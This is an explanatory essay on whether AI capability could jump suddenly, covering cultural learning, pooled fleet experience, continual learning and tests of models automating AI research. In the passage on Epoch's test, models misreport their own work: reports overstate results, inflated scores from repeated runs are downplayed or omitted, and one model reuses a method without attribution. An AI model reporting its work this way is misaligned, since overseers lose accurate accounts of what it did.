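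AI developers don't waste learning in this way, Pope argues, because a training run accumulates everything in one set of weights. They often start a new model from scratch, but they give it much more computing power than the last. If each model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or a third as much as the new one. Even if a developer could reuse all of that earlier computing perfectly, it would add only a third to what the new model already gets.

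Fleets complicate this, because frozen copies do lose what they learn when their sessions end. If a developer uses as much computing power to run the copies as to train the model, learning from everything the copies do would only double the amount that goes into learning, which is far less than a factor of 100,000. But computing power is a poor measure of the loss if sessions contain information that the developer can't get anywhere else.

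### What culture changed

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals passed on information by means other than genes long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys can absorb a lot by watching.

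Pope's own arithmetic makes this a serious objection. If animals kept even one update in ten million, their traditions should have outpaced their genes by a factor of about 120. Pigeons and bighorn sheep have improved their routes over generations, which shows that some animals do pass on useful learning. Something besides the ability to pass on learning must explain why human culture grew so rapidly.

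Kulveit suggests that culture started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas competed and spread across many brains. This search found fire, language and trade, any of which could have opened up many further improvements. To illustrate how sudden such a change can be, he imagines a fantasy world where anyone who exactly repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a useful spell. Our ancestors might have been more than able to pass the string on and still gained nothing until somebody stumbled on it.

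One of Pope's defenders answered that animals can't pass on much general knowledge without symbolic language, so their traditions never reached the point where they gained more knowledge through learning than they lost when animals died. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. His argument is stronger, but it shows only that we can't rule out a jump in AI. Nobody knows whether AI is missing an equivalent of the 128 bits.

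In a 2019 argument, cumulative culture is a reason to expect AI to improve suddenly. The argument draws on the computer model by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, in which larger brains and greater knowledge drive each other. The model offers a reason why the small genetic difference between humans and other apes could have made humans so much more successful. By analogy, if AI is held back mainly by poor individual learning, it could improve very quickly once it passes the threshold at which learning from others becomes worthwhile. The argument includes the caveat that the cultural explanation of human success is only one of several.

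A simple calculation shows the appeal of the threshold idea and a weakness in it. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a fixed share of what it inherits.

| Share of inherited knowledge kept | Units after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100 |

Increasing knowledge retention from 90% to 99% raises the limit on accumulated knowledge tenfold without making anyone cleverer. But the population needs many generations to reach that limit, because it still discovers only one unit of knowledge at a time. For a sudden jump, existing knowledge must also speed up new discoveries, as writing and scientific instruments did.

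Even the human jump was slow if we count generations. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, or 15,000 generations at 20 years each, and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. An AI developer that retrained every six months would need 7,500 years to get through 15,000 generations, and one that retrained every five hours would need less than nine years. We can't tell from the human record which figure is closer, because a round of AI training may add far more or far less than a human generation did.

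### Whether the human jump counts as evidence

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, accepts some of Pope's distinctions but thinks humanity's rapid jump in capability is still evidence that AI could change suddenly. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had remained devoted to spreading their genes, we would surely worry less about sudden changes in AI. Mowshowitz argues that what actually happened should therefore make us worry more.

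Pope answers that evolution's wastefulness made a human jump nearly certain, whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump. Suppose we start out 30% confident that there is such a general tendency, and suppose it would have guaranteed the human jump. If humans had only a 10% chance of a jump without it, observing the jump should raise our confidence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. If they had a 90% chance without it, our confidence should rise only to 32%. Pope's reasoning is valid, but he needs to be confident about why the human jump happened, and Kulveit's objections are good reason not to be.

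Pope thinks AI could progress rapidly if AIs did much of the research on AI, or if they sought out new data that would teach them useful skills. But he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans, with room for experiments along the way. He also expects current methods of controlling AI to keep working reasonably well.

Mowshowitz thinks these two routes closely resemble what culture did for humans, who worked out how to train one another and produced better training material. He sees no reason why progress couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if AIs as good as human researchers ran faster and in large numbers. He also objects that experiments on today's models are reassuring only if the results still hold for much more capable ones, which is the point in dispute.

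Later in the exchange, Pope argued that self-improvement depends on reliable grading, a point that matters more for fleets than his history does. Chess and formal proofs have dependable tests, but no quick test can show which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

### Pooling the experience of every copy

Patel thinks real work could supply what such tests can't. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) quotes his view that AIs that can learn on the job as people do might produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even without further progress in algorithms. One copy might learn bookkeeping at a dental practice while another learned to manage a warehouse. If a developer merged what they learned, every copy would have experience of both jobs, and eventually of nearly every job in the economy.

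This can become an explosion only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. If a developer starts with one unit of experience and collects another each month, it reaches ten units after nine months. The time needed for each later tenfold increase depends on how much more people use the improved model.

| Effect of each tenfold increase in experience on use | First tenfold increase | Second | Third |
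|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 9 months | 45 months | 225 months |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Multiplies it by 20 | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |

Progress speeds up only if use of a model grows faster than the stock of experience. That could happen for a while when the model first becomes good enough to do a common job, but use can't grow twentyfold many times before the model runs out of customers. Pooled experience could therefore make a model much better at most jobs without setting off runaway growth.

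The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks existing training methods could get closer to human learning than Patel allows. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. Current AIs judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree. If he is right, pooling could become more effective gradually, and people would have no single breakthrough to take as a warning.

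### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI will need a long period of real work before it becomes superhuman at most things. Models get good at what they can practise, but developers lack the data to let them practise most jobs. The internet contains millions of working programs, but for many other tasks it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

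Reed argues that even better algorithms that could learn from much less data wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doesn't think developers can simulate all of it. An AI confined to a data centre would have trouble telling whether it was getting better at a task it had never done. Some information, such as whether customers will prefer a new product to the old one, doesn't exist until people act.

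Even in programming, practice tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A model that improved itself using such tests might only appear to approach superintelligence. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

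Evidence from ordinary work supports part of this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers spend a lot of effort teaching models specific skills, such as making PowerPoint slides. He infers that they don't expect the models to learn these skills on the job. But he acknowledges that it may just be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it again.

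Reed is less convincing about continual learning. He doubts that developers could create a good general learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But Byrnes points out that human brains have barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savanna, and people have since learned to do accounting and build cities and computers. Our ancestors' brains evolved without practice at any of these tasks. An AI might likewise become a good general learner by practising a limited range of tasks, then learn the rest on the job. It would still need to try things in the world and wait for results, as people did.

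Reed and Patel agree more than they seem to. If practice data comes only from real work, a fleet with millions of users is the best way to collect it. If Reed is right, the fleet's progress will depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and agree to share their data. This is reassuring for anyone worried about a superintelligence appearing without warning from a closed data centre. It is much less reassuring about hacking or AI research, where developers already have plenty of practice material.

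### Whether models can invent training methods

AI research matters most for speed because progress there could remove other limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, used this argument against Patel in 2025. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the required research. He imagined that developers would start with makeshift training runs on real work, first weekly and then daily, and find a better method later.

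*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether models can do AI research. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one, with no internet access and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

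Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal training time and left out improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models' reports suggested that they had done better, but the models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a useless method look good by chance. Both recognised in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores, yet Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its report and Sol left them out. A developer that trained the next generation on such reports could lock in mistakes, as Byrnes fears.

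Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Social learning evidently helped Astra more than individual learning had helped Sol, but knowing about a method didn't guarantee that a model could make it work.

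This comparison covers only one problem, and it sets a high bar for the models because SDPO was a success that researchers chose to publish. Most people with the same budget probably wouldn't have invented anything as good. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between engineering and research. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

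Models do better when they can apply a known method. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which got only 15% of the way in Epoch's test, trained a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

These results may date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Outsiders have trouble seeing how much AI research has already sped up inside companies. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the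 evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

For now, AI can speed up the many routine parts of AI research, which may be enough to make each generation of models arrive sooner. The fastest forecasts also require models to replace the people who come up with new methods, and the evidence doesn't yet show that models can do this.

### Why developers may release models sooner

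In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicts that the leading developer's advantage would grow once models learn mainly from being used, especially in work where extra copies keep encountering new things. The best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve it further. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because switching to another company's AI would be like firing an employee who had spent months getting to know the business.

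Patel also expects developers to release their best models sooner. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. In those four months, a competitor with a weaker model on the market could have been learning from its users. At Cursor's pace, it could have completed nearly 600 rounds of training.

Checks before release would also be less useful if the model kept changing afterwards. Patel compares keeping such a model safe to raising children, who may pick up dangerous ideas when they go out into the world. Their parents can only hope to have given them enough sense to resist those ideas.
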